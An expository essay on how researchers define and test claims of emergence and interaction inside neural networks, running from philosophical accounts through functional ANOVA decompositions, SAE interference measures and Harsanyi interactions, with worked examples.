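# Emergence and interaction inside neural networks: what the terms mean and how each claim is tested

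## What researchers mean when they say that structure emerges or that parts interact

Researchers say that a structure or ability emerges in a neural network when it appears in the network as a whole but its parts lack it when taken one at a time. They say that two parts interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. Both definitions are loose, and researchers use the two words for several different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

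In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) list different meanings of the related term "synergy" just within research on the internals of language models: an interaction effect between two components, a mechanism spread over several layers, or an overlap of several representations. They argue that without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare such claims or even properly dispute them. They propose one precise meaning of emergence among several, in which a system is emergent only if several parts jointly carry information that none of them carries alone.

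### What can be observed in a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Most work on emergence and interaction concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position for a given input.

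Every component reads from this running vector and adds its own result back into it, so researchers call it the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer turns the incoming vector x into

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, and then x″ = x′ + m(x′).

The terms h₁ to hₙ come from attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies a transformed mixture of those tokens' vectors to the current position. The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function. In the simplest version, that function turns negative numbers into zero.

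Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large learned set. Each direction is called an SAE latent, and people usually label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Another autoencoder trained on the same activations can learn different latents. The word "component" covers any part that a researcher can record or alter on its own, whether a neuron, a head, a layer or a latent.

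Researchers test claims about emergence and interaction with a few common tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from an activation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as its average, to see what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and records how the output changes. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain a variable is. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y.

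In this architecture, the outputs of two heads can add in the residual stream and then interact in an MLP neuron. Suppose that two heads in one layer each write either 0 or 1 along the same direction of the stream, so that the stream holds the sum of their contributions, a + b. A neuron in the MLP layer then computes max(0, a + b − 1.5), which is 0.5 when both heads write 1 and 0 otherwise. If each head writes 1 half the time, independently of the other, the entropy of whether the neuron fires is about 0.81 bits. Knowing one head's output removes about 0.31 bits of that uncertainty, and knowing both outputs removes all of it.

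### One sentence read in six ways

Consider the sentence "a new feature emerges from the interaction of two heads". Let the first head write to the stream that a negation came earlier, and the second that the current word is one of praise. Let the supposed feature be an SAE latent in a later layer that is active on phrases such as "not good". Someone who writes the sentence may have any of these claims in mind:

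| Reading | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The activation for negated praise differs from a baseline plus one shift for negation plus one shift for praise. | In phrases with neither property, one of them or both, the separate shifts add up to the joint shift, within noise. |
| Outputs | The effect of a negation on the model's next-word scores depends on whether the word is one of praise. | A negation moves the scores by the same amount with praise and without it. |
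| Statistics | The two heads' activations together carry information about negated praise that neither carries alone. | One head's activation already carries everything that the pair carries. |
| Prediction | A variable computed over both heads predicts the network's later state in a way that the heads, taken singly, do not. | A single head's activation predicts that later state equally well. |
| Meaning | The latent varies with negated praise, as people labelled it beforehand. | The latent is as active on "not blue" as on "not good", or inactive on fresh examples of negated praise. |
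| Causation | Changing the latent, and nothing else, changes what the model does. | Researchers set the latent to zero, or raise it, and the model's behaviour stays the same. |

The toy neuron shows that one reading can be true while another is false. Its response is non-additive whatever happens downstream, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, no output depends on it and the causal claim is false. If the two heads are always on together or off together in the data, each half the time, then one head determines the neuron's state and the second adds no information. The statistical claim is then false, even though no weight has changed.

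Even the geometric claim depends on where in the network it is tested. Just after two heads in the same layer write to the residual stream, the stream is additive in their outputs by construction. An interaction between them can appear only after a later nonlinear step. The same is not true of heads in different layers, because the later head can read what the earlier one wrote.

### Weak and strong emergence

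Philosophers argued about emergence long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1925, C. D. Broad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, held that nobody could deduce an emergent whole's characteristic properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. He also thought that the lower-level features completely determine the emergent ones.

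His criterion developed into what philosophers now call strong emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Consciousness aside, nothing in a neural network is strongly emergent, because every activation follows by arithmetic from the weights and the input. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, concludes that a trained network's capacity to predict is not strongly emergent either. A single artificial neuron lacks that capacity, but the network's numbers and the rules for combining them fully determine it. On her account, the outputs are hard to foresee because there are so many operations, because they are so nonlinear, and because the network is given new data.

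Weak emergence is more useful here, though its two best-known definitions differ. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level, so emergence depends partly on the observer. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, wanted a definition that does not depend on anyone's expectations. He starts from two hallmarks: underlying processes constitute and generate an emergent phenomenon, yet the phenomenon is somehow autonomous from them. He then considers a system of small parts whose states change according to a rule, the microdynamic. A large-scale state built wholly out of the parts' states is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, "but only by simulation".

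Bedau illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns are easy to predict. The "glider", a pattern of five living cells, cycles through four phases and moves one cell diagonally every four steps, forever. The R pentomino, also five cells, throws off debris and gliders in no obvious order. Bedau writes that the only known way to find out whether it grows without limit is to run the rule and watch. He insists that this isn't due to human weakness, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps if no shorter derivation exists.

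Bedau's definition of weak emergence is too broad when applied to neural networks. Running a network on an input is already a simulation in his sense, because it applies a fixed rule repeatedly, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting most of what large networks do. Much of a network's activity would then be a candidate for weak emergence, including patterns of no interest to researchers. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain raises the general form of this worry. She argues that non-derivability alone does not make a large-scale state weakly emergent, and she adds the requirement of algorithmic compressibility, which means that the large-scale states have a description much shorter than a full listing of them. This second requirement is the more important one for claims about a latent or a group of heads, because it is met only if there is some regularity that a researcher could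 state.

Chalmers also reprints his 1990 note that treats connectionist networks, the neural networks of that time, as a core example of emergence, because complex and interesting behaviour comes from simple units combined in simple ways. A program in the business language COBOL feels less emergent to him, because a programmer put the complexity there by hand. He ends with a looser definition: emergent properties are those that were not among the goals of a system's designer. Modern language models fit this definition well, since their makers set a training objective and let training determine the internal structure. But the definition concerns how a structure came about, and none of the six readings in the table follows from it.

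### Emergence as the failure of aggregativity

In the abstract of *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt observes that most philosophical accounts make emergence incompatible with reduction, while most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. His example of the scientists' usage is an electronic oscillator. An inductance, a capacitor and a resistor wired to a voltage source in the right way form a circuit that oscillates, though no part oscillates alone. Engineers can derive the frequency from the properties of the parts, so the oscillation is emergent in this sense and also fully explained.

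Organisation takes endless forms, so Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, defines its absence. A property of a system is aggregative, a mere sum or collection of the parts' properties, if it meets four conditions:

1. Intersubstitution: the property stays the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. Size scaling: when one adds or removes parts, the property keeps its character and changes at most in amount.
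3. Decomposition and reaggregation: the property stays the same when one takes the system apart into groups and puts it together again.
4. Linearity: no parts cooperate with or inhibit one another in producing the property.

A property is emergent when it fails one or more of these four conditions. Wimsatt concedes in a note that the conditions may not be fully independent. They are hard to meet. Mass and a few other conserved quantities in physics meet all four however an object is divided. Volume does not, because salt and water take up less space once the salt has dissolved.

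Wimsatt uses the example of a chain of amplifiers. The total amplification is the product of the separate ratios, so the order and grouping of the amplifiers make no difference, and adding another only changes the amount. A product counts as aggregative here because it becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale, the scale on which people hear loudness. But the amplifiers cannot be exchanged freely if they are wired partly in parallel. Real amplifiers are also linear only within a range, and outside that range their order matters even in a simple chain. Wimsatt warns that people often establish aggregativity under special conditions and then forget those conditions.

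The same checks apply to attention heads. If their outputs are held fixed, the heads of one layer contribute to the residual stream aggregatively. Reordering or regrouping them does not change the stream, and removing one subtracts only that head's output. Swapping a head in an early layer with one in a late layer, however, generally changes the result. The toy neuron fails the linearity condition.

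Wimsatt also stresses that a property can be aggregative under one division into parts and not under another. This is a problem for neural networks because researchers choose whether to count neurons, heads or SAE latents as the parts. A claim that two parts interact is incomplete without the division used, the quantity measured and, as with the amplifiers, the measurement scale.

In The Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys discusses image-recognition networks whose inner layers researchers had mapped back to pixels. The first layer turned out to represent edges, and the next combinations of edges. Humphreys thinks that finding this orderly composition undermines the original impression of emergence. On Wimsatt's definition, by contrast, explaining how parts combine does not rule out emergence. Humphreys adds that, as far as he knew, it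 was an open question whether the readable representations were an artifact of the mapping. He doubts that a single account of emergence is near, because there is too little agreement about its core cases for a counterexample to refute any account.

### Abilities that appear with scale, and structure that comes from training

Much of the public argument about emergence in language models has concerned abilities rather than internal structure. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if large models have it and small models don't, so that extrapolating from the small models would not predict it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell recount the dispute that followed in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). A standard example was three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion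 scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that for some of these abilities the jump comes from how answers are scored. For example, if a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns a point only when the whole answer is right, its score is p⁴. As p rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score goes from about 1% to 13% to 66%. When each correct digit earns credit, the same models improve smoothly. Other researchers have questioned how far this explanation generalises, and others attribute the abilities to larger models' better use of examples in the prompt and to training in following instructions.

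Whichever side is right about the curves, plotting a network's scores against its size doesn't show how the network works inside. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't work until someone adds its last control loop. Adding the loop makes the program's performance jump without anything having emerged.

Researchers also commonly use "emerges" in a still weaker sense, to mean that the network acquired a structure in training without anyone having asked for it. Krakauer and colleagues cite such claims about numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. Researchers can test a claim of this kind by comparing the trained network with an untrained one and checking what the training objective rewarded. The claim implies nothing about whether parts combine non-additively or whether the model uses the structure.

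### The conditions of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases with evidence from inside the network. At minimum, they require a coarse-graining, meaning a small set of large-scale variables that predicts what the system will do without the microscopic detail. Fluid dynamics is the standard example because it predicts a flow from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecule. This requirement does not depend on whether the change is sudden.

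They then list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when scientists speak of emergence. Scaling means that a new internal organisation with a simpler description arises as a system gains generic parts. Criticality is a rapid change of organisation, as in a phase transition. Compression means that the system itself uses compressed internal representations. Novel bases are new internal "alphabets" for encoding regularities. Generalisation is the use of capabilities from one task to solve others.

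Language models raise a special problem, which Krakauer and colleagues describe by distinguishing "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, such as a crystal or a gas, complex structure comes from many nearly identical parts following simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces electricity under pressure without having been designed or trained to. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, extract large amounts of structured information from a complex environment and adjust their parts one by one. Complex behaviour is less surprising in these systems because the complexity came from the environment. They therefore say that a claim of emergence in a knowledge-in system should identify both a large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it. Flocking birds meet this standard, since each bird follows rules about separation,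 alignment and cohesion, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles.

The three would hardly call a global property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, yet they accept as emergent the receptive fields of visual neurons, which evolution or learning shaped. The distinction therefore depends on a judgement about where programming ends, which is a matter of degree. They also note that the more of the world's structure is already present in language, the weaker any claim of emergence in a language model becomes, because the model may match its data detail by detail without an internal coarse-grained model.

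"Double descent", in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, does not meet this standard for emergence, because ordinary linear regression also shows it under suitable conditions. Krakauer and colleagues find more promise in work by Guth and Ménard, still in preparation in 2025, on a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition). In that network, the error peaks where the spectrum of the learned weights changes from exponential to scale-free, which suggests an internal reorganisation.

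For Krakauer and colleagues, the closest candidate for emergence among systems like language models is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. A board state is a coarse-grained variable with an obvious meaning, and the finding did not involve an increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues still do not call it emergent. They see only weak evidence that the network relies on the board representation when it predicts a legal move. Another group has also described the same internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compressed than it first appeared.

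## Representations that are not the sum of their parts

A network's representation of two factors is non-additive when the activation for both together differs from a baseline plus the separate contribution of each. A factor is anything about the input that a researcher can vary, such as which word appears or which grammatical role it has. Suppose that each factor is either absent (0) or present (1), and write x(a,b) for the activation. The representation is additive if the following quantity, the interaction contrast, is zero:

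x(1,1) − x(1,0) − x(0,1) + x(0,0).

For negated praise, the four activations could come from "not good", "not blue", "very good" and "very blue". If the contrast is zero, negation shifts the activation by the same vector whether or not the word expresses praise.

### The functional ANOVA

Many factors have more than two values, and some experiments vary three factors at once. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) extends the contrast to these cases. Let E stand for an average over inputs, with a subscript where the average runs over one factor only. For two factors A and B, the terms are:

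- mean: μ = E[x]
- single-factor terms: x_A(a) = E_b[x(a,b)] − μ and x_B(b) = E_a[x(a,b)] − μ
- interaction term: x_AB(a,b) = x(a,b) − μ − x_A(a) − x_B(b)

The interaction term x_AB is what remains of x after subtracting the other terms, so x = μ + x_A + x_B + x_AB holds exactly for any network and any two factors. Experiments can't refute this identity, but they can show how large each term is and whether it has any pattern.

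The sizes are easy to compare when the factors vary independently, as they do if a researcher runs every combination equally often. The interaction term then averages to zero over b for any fixed a, because E_b[x_AB(a,b)] = (μ + x_A(a)) − μ − x_A(a) − 0 = 0. The average inner product of x_A and x_AB is therefore also zero, since x_A(a) does not change while b varies. The same argument covers every other pair of terms. When one expands the squared length of x − μ, all the cross-products vanish on average:

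E‖x − μ‖² = E‖x_A‖² + E‖x_B‖² + E‖x_AB‖².

Dividing each term on the right by the left side gives its share of the total variation.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, give the version for three factors, which they use on prompts about calendar months. It has a mean, three single-factor terms, three pairwise terms and one three-way term:

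x = μ + x_A + x_B + x_C + x_AB + x_BC + x_CA + x_ABC.

To get a pairwise term, one first averages over the third factor: x_AB = E_c[x] − μ − x_A − x_B. The three-way term is what remains after subtracting all the others. For example, if a, b and c are each +1 or −1 and a coordinate of the activation equals their product, all the variation in that coordinate is three-way, because averaging over any one factor gives zero. The method needs a prompt for every combination of values, so three factors with twelve values each require 12³ = 1,728 prompts.

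Factors such as word and part of speech are often correlated in ordinary text, because some words are mostly verbs and others mostly nouns. Suppose that a and b are each +1 or −1, equally often, with correlation 0.5, and that x = a + b, which is additive. The average of x when a = 1 is 1.5, because b tends to be positive too, and the average when b = 1 is also 1.5. The single-factor terms at a = b = 1 therefore add up to 3, but the true value is 2, so the calculated interaction is −1 even though x has none. A researcher can avoid this error by giving every combination of factor values equal weight in the averages, instead of weighting each by how often it occurs in the text.

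### One set of numbers, several interactions

Take one coordinate of an activation, with these values:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 1 | 2 |
| A present | 3 | 6 |

The contrast is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If the first cell is the reference point, A contributes 2 and B contributes 1, so the expected value in the last cell is 4 and the interaction is the remaining 2. The functional ANOVA instead measures from the mean, 3. The presence of A then contributes 1.5 and the presence of B contributes 1, so the interaction in the last cell is 6 − 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the first cell and −0.5 in the other two. Both methods are correct and give the same contrast. Harsanyi interactions, which researchers compute from a model's outputs on masked inputs, follow the reference-point convention.

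The mean in turn depends on which inputs the researcher uses, so the measured interaction can change even though the network does not. If A is present in a fraction p of the inputs and B, independently, in a fraction q, the interaction in the last cell is 2(1 − p)(1 − q). This is 1.62 when each factor is present in a tenth of inputs and 0.02 when each is present in nine tenths. As both fractions approach zero, the interaction approaches 2, the value measured from the first cell. The interaction's share of the total variation is 7.1% when each factor is present in half of inputs, 5.4% at one tenth and 1.6% at nine tenths.

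Taking logarithms removes the interaction, because log 6 − log 3 − log 2 + log 1 = 0. The original numbers combine by multiplication, like the gains of Wimsatt's amplifiers. A statement about the size of an interaction therefore needs to specify the scale, the reference point and the distribution of inputs.

Geoffrey Loftus raised this problem in psychology in 1978, warning that many interactions in memory experiments reveal little about memory itself. The percentage of words that people recall need not rise in proportion to the strength of their memories, and stretching the scale can remove the interaction. David Cox's 1984 review of interaction in statistics also separated interactions that transforming the response can remove from those that it can't. If B raises the response when A is absent and lowers it when A is present, the interaction is a crossover. It survives every order-preserving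 change of scale, because no such change can turn a rise into a fall. In the table above, B raises the response in both rows and A raises it in both columns, so a change of scale can remove the interaction.

An invertible linear change of an activation vector's coordinates cannot create or remove an interaction, but it can change the interaction's share by stretching some directions more than others. Later layers apply linear maps to the activation, usually after a normalisation step, so one defensible choice is to measure the share on the scale that the next part of the network uses.

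### How much of a word's representation is non-additive

In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), Houghton, Zhou and colleagues applied the two-factor decomposition to words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". The factors were the word form (the item) and its grammatical class. They ran a separate analysis on nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They used every word form that appeared at least ten times in each class in a set of 41,095 English sentences, which gave 78 forms for the noun-verb analysis and 49 for the subject-object analysis.

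They used six transformers, three sizes from each of two families. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text, and the OPT-BabyLM models on a small corpus resembling the language available to children. At each layer, they averaged each word's activations within each class and decomposed the resulting table of vectors. They weighted every cell equally, so a word's preference for one class could not produce the spurious interaction described above.

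At layer 0, where the network has only looked up the token, the interaction's share was between 0.0009 and 0.0088. This near-zero start is mainly a check on the method, since the vector for "walk" is almost the same in both classes before any context arrives. The interaction's share rose through the layers, reaching 0.096 to 0.245 for nouns and verbs and 0.045 to 0.094 for subjects and objects. The item term always had the largest share, at 0.66 or more.

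These percentages are shares of the variation between the cells of the table, which excludes most of the variation in activations. At the deepest layer, the item accounted for 19–38% of all the variation in single-token activations, the class for 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%. The rest was specific to the word's context.

Noise alone can produce an apparent interaction of this size. If context accounts for 60% of a token's variation, an average over 18 examples still contains noise equal to about 3% of the variation, and about half of that would end up in the interaction term. Houghton and colleagues removed this noise by splitting each word's examples into two halves and decomposing each half separately. If the two estimates of the interaction are g₁ = g + e₁ and g₂ = g + e₂, with independent errors that average to zero, then the average of g₁·g₂ is ‖g‖². On artificial vectors with an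 interaction share of 0.100, the method returned a median of 0.1007. On vectors with no interaction, it returned zero, with a false-positive rate of about 5%, as expected.

The preceding words could also explain the result, because verbs and nouns follow different words. One test of this used a linear map, trained only on words outside the study, to predict each token's activation from the previous token's. The map accounted for 8–21% of the interaction at the deepest layer, and a small nonlinear network changed that share by at most 3 percentage points. The test is informative but limited, because a transformer can also use information from earlier tokens that can't be recovered from the previous token's activation.

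The interaction's share hardly depended on the choice of scale in these models. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changed the share for the largest Pythia model from 0.238 to 0.242. The class term changed more, from 0.124 to 0.086. Houghton and colleagues point out that a hidden layer matters only relative to the part of the network that uses it, so they repeated the measurement after the final linear map to next-word scores. The interaction's share changed by at most 0.045.

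The terms of a functional ANOVA are orthogonal only on average over inputs, and their vectors can still point in similar directions. In the six models, between 7% and 24% of the interaction's squared length lay within the space spanned by the item and class vectors, several times the share expected by chance. The interaction also carried information about class, because a word such as "walk" has its own noun–verb difference in addition to the one it shares with other words. After the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general was removed, a probe still distinguished a single word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% accuracy in the largest OPT-BabyLM model and 94% in the largest Pythia model, against about 50% with shuffled labels.

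### Why some non-additivity comes for free

A nonzero interaction is weak evidence that a network has learned anything special about a combination. Houghton and colleagues show this with small networks, each with a single hidden layer, trained on artificial languages. Each language had 60 word forms, four classes and 400 contexts. Its next-token probabilities depended on a weighted sum of scores for the form, the class, the context and, in some languages, the form–class pairing.

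When the pairing had no effect in a language, the scores were purely additive, so there was no interaction to learn. Networks whose neurons turn negative inputs into zero still represented one. At the widest layer, the interaction's median share was only 0.0056, but the method detected it in 45% of runs, nine times the expected false-alarm rate. Purely linear networks cannot represent an interaction here, because a linear map of additive inputs is additive.

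Normalisation has the same effect without any such neurons. Transformers typically rescale a vector before each attention or MLP layer, and a simplified version of this step divides the vector by its length. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0, 1), A adds (1, 0, 0) and B adds (0, 1, 0), so the contributions of A and B are additive before the division. After it, the third coordinate is 1 for the baseline, 0.71 with A or B alone and 0.58 with both. The contrast is 0.58 − 0.71 − 0.71 + 1 = 0.16.

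The additive updates of the residual stream therefore don't make the network's representations additive in its inputs. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues more broadly that the stream is not linear with respect to anything researchers can make much use of, though adding vectors to it does seem to work in some cases. Nearly every layer contains a nonlinear step, so some interaction is almost certain. Its pattern and its size relative to a suitable comparison are more informative than its existence.

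### When the additive model is only an approximation

Some researchers start from a fitted model of what a layer does and treat the part that it misses as interaction. *On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses this approach to study how surrounding words affect a target word. The experimenters kept the target word and the sentence frame fixed and varied the words around it. They then split the change from one layer to the next as follows:

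h′ = T(h) + r.

Here h and h′ are the target token's vectors before and after the layer, T is a fitted "tokenwise" map, and r is the residual. Because T depends only on h, any new information the layer brings in from other tokens should end up in r.

In this study, the variation caused by changing the category of the surrounding words was more concentrated in the residual than in the raw update. Permutation tests showed significant structure in Pythia, LLaMA and Mamba models with 160 million to 70 billion parameters. Mamba is a state-space model and has no attention heads. Injecting a category's residual direction also changed the network's output selectively where the interaction signal was clean. Directions computed without subtracting T were less precise and sometimes had the opposite effect, which is evidence that the subtraction removes something irrelevant to the context.

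"Interaction" has a broader meaning here than in the functional ANOVA. If a head adds the same vector to every target word whenever "not" came earlier, that vector is part of the residual, because T does not take the earlier token as input. But in a table of target words against contexts, the vector is a single-factor effect of the context, and the interaction term is zero. A large residual shows that other tokens matter or that T fits badly, and neither implies that target and context combine non-additively.

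How closely T fits depends on what kind of map T is. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, used a very similar decomposition on seven Transformer and Mamba models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For each activation, Yoo found the 64 most similar activations and fitted a linear map from one layer to the next on that neighbourhood. Yoo then replaced the layer's real output with T(h) and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions generally changed more where the fit was worse, with an average rank correlation between 0.32 and 0.91 depending on the model.

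Yoo also compared the linear maps with small nonlinear networks that also took one token at a time as input. Where the linear maps had the largest errors, the nonlinear networks reduced the average relative error from 0.62 to 0.57 and the disturbance to the model's output by about two thirds. Because they had no access to other tokens, the error they removed was not due to interaction between tokens. Where the linear maps fitted well, the nonlinear networks did worse (0.26 against 0.18), so a more flexible class of models does not guarantee a better fit in practice. Yoo concludes that "interaction" in this framework is relative to the class of maps the researcher allows.

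Yoo also finds that the residual and the tokenwise update point in different directions, often more than 60 degrees apart. We should expect weak alignment even if the residual were noise, because ordinary least-squares fitting leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions on the training data. The residual's correlation with changes in the output is better evidence that the residual matters to the model's computation.

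### Overlap that is possible and overlap that occurs

Parts can also interact in a measurement when the vectors themselves simply add. An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of directions d_i, each multiplied by the activity z_i of its latent. The sum is additive by construction, but its squared length is not. For two latents with directions of length 1,

‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂‖² = z₁² + z₂² + 2(d₁·d₂)z₁z₂.

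The last term depends on both latents, and researchers call it interference. They usually measure interference by the overlap d₁·d₂ alone. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) object that two directions may overlap strongly without their latents ever being active together. They define the effective interference of latents i and j as

I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij,

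where ρ is the overlap of the directions, π is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their activities on those inputs. A pair with an overlap of 0.5 that is active together on one input in a thousand, with an average product of 4, has an effective interference of 0.002. A pair with an overlap of only 0.05 that is active together on one input in ten, with the same average product, has 0.02, ten times as much.

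Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, of which about 40 are active on a given token. The layer's vectors have 768 entries, so at most 768 of the latents' directions can be mutually perpendicular. During training, the total squared overlap between directions rose, while squared effective interference, which is measured on real data, fell from its peak. Someone who analyzed only the directions would have concluded that interference was still growing.

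The likely reason is easiest to see in an SAE that uses the same directions for reading and rebuilding. If an activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, reading it along d₁ gives z₁ + ρz₂ instead of z₁. The error disappears if ρ = 0, so training pushes ρ toward 0 for latents that are often active together. It has little of this effect on pairs that are rarely active together.

An SAE with separate reading directions can instead read latent 1 along a direction perpendicular to d₂, even when d₁ and d₂ overlap. In SAEs of this kind, the magnitudes of the positive and negative cross-terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the rebuilt activation. They partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15–25%, so a small net value does not rule out large interactions.

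These numbers measure how a particular SAE divides up an activation. Costa and Tolooshams say that effective interference does not imply that a latent is meaningful or has any causal role. It also does not show that the model's response to two factors is non-additive, because the rebuilt vector is a plain sum.

### Controls for a claim of non-additivity

An untrained network is the most direct control for interaction that the architecture produces without training. Researchers run the same inputs through a network of the same design with random weights and decompose its activations in the same way. Any interaction in that network comes from the nonlinear steps and the inputs, so only the excess in the trained network can reflect learning. Houghton and colleagues report no such comparison for their transformers. Results from the small networks trained on additive languages suggest that the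 architecture alone produces little interaction, but those networks had one hidden layer and no attention. It is therefore still unknown how much of the 0.05 to 0.24 comes from training.

Shuffled pairings control for noise. Randomly reassigning the labels "noun" and "verb" among the occurrences of each word removes real differences between the classes on average but keeps the sampling noise, so the interaction that remains shows how much noise alone can produce. A comparison with an untrained network is still needed, because an untrained network's interactions also depend on the correct labels and would also exceed those in shuffled data.

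A held-out fit tests the additive model on data that was not used to fit it. In the table of four values, the model uses the first three cells to predict 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 for the last one, but the observed value is 6. Held-out data is essential for fitted maps such as Yoo's, because a linear map between vectors with hundreds of entries can usually reproduce 64 examples perfectly, and its error on those examples would then not show whether the additive model is right. Yoo therefore used 2,000 texts for training and a separate 500 for testing.

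The split halves in the study of nouns and verbs hold out sentences rather than words, so they show that a word's interaction recurs in new sentences containing the same word, but not that it follows a rule that extends to new words. With only two classes, the interaction amounts to one nearly free vector per word, so predicting it for an unseen word would require some further regularity, such as similar vectors for words with similar meanings.

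Finally, a richer additive baseline guards against mistaking a poor model's errors for an interaction. When a table has a separate entry for every value of each factor, as in the study of words, the additive model is as general as it can be for those two factors, but it can still omit a third. For example, if some words occur late in the sentence as verbs but early as nouns, a simple effect of position will look like an interaction between word and class until the model includes a term for position. When the baseline is a restricted map, it can be made nonlinear in each factor separately, still without any term that combines them. If the residual then shrinks to the level of noise, the parts do add up, and the first model was wrong only about their separate contributions.

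## Outputs that depend on several inputs jointly

A network's output depends on several inputs jointly when the effect of one input depends on which others are present. Researchers can measure this from the network's outputs, without recording activations. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have produced about 20 papers on one such measure, the Harsanyi interaction. They argue that a small number of these interactions account for a trained network's response to a given input. They call the interactions "primitive inference patterns" and, in some papers, "symbolic concepts" that the network encodes.

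### The Harsanyi interaction

The economist John Harsanyi published the formula in 1963 in a paper on bargaining, where it assigns a part of a group's payoff to each subgroup of players. In a neural network, the players are inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Researchers choose n inputs and one number v to represent the output, usually the log odds of the correct class or next word, log(p/(1 − p)). They mask an input by replacing it with a baseline value, such as its average over the dataset. The interaction of a set S of inputs is

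I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where v(T) is the output when the inputs in T are present and all others are masked. The number of inputs in S, written |S|, is the interaction's order.

For example, let v be a classifier's log odds that a review is negative, and suppose that the phrase "not good" gives these outputs:

| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0.5 |
| "good" | −2 |
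| "not good" | 1.5 |

The interactions for the single words are 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for "not" and −2 − 0 = −2 for "good". The interaction for the pair is 1.5 − 0.5 − (−2) + 0 = 3. This is the interaction contrast again, computed on an output with the fully masked input as the reference point. The interaction is a crossover, because "good" lowers the score when "not" is masked and raises it when "not" is present.

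### A sum that is correct for any function

In the example, the output with both words masked and the three interactions add up to 0 + 0.5 − 2 + 3 = 1.5, the output for the full phrase. The same is true for every masked version of every input:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} I(T), where I(∅) = v(∅).

To prove it, we substitute the definition of I(T) and collect the terms that contain a given output v(L). Each set T that contains L and is contained in S contributes +1 to the coefficient of v(L) if T has an even number of members outside L, and −1 if it has an odd number. If S has d more members than L, these contributions sum to (1 − 1)^d by the binomial theorem. The sum is 1 when L = S and 0 otherwise, so only v(S) remains.

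Zhang's group calls this the "universal matching property". The proof uses no facts about neural networks, and a table of 1,024 random numbers, one for each subset of ten words, would also have this property. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), the group also proved that the Harsanyi interaction is the "unique faithful metric" for the effects of such patterns. Unique here means that only one set of values solves the equations above, which doesn't show that the network computes its answer by detecting those patterns. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang acknowledged that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation".

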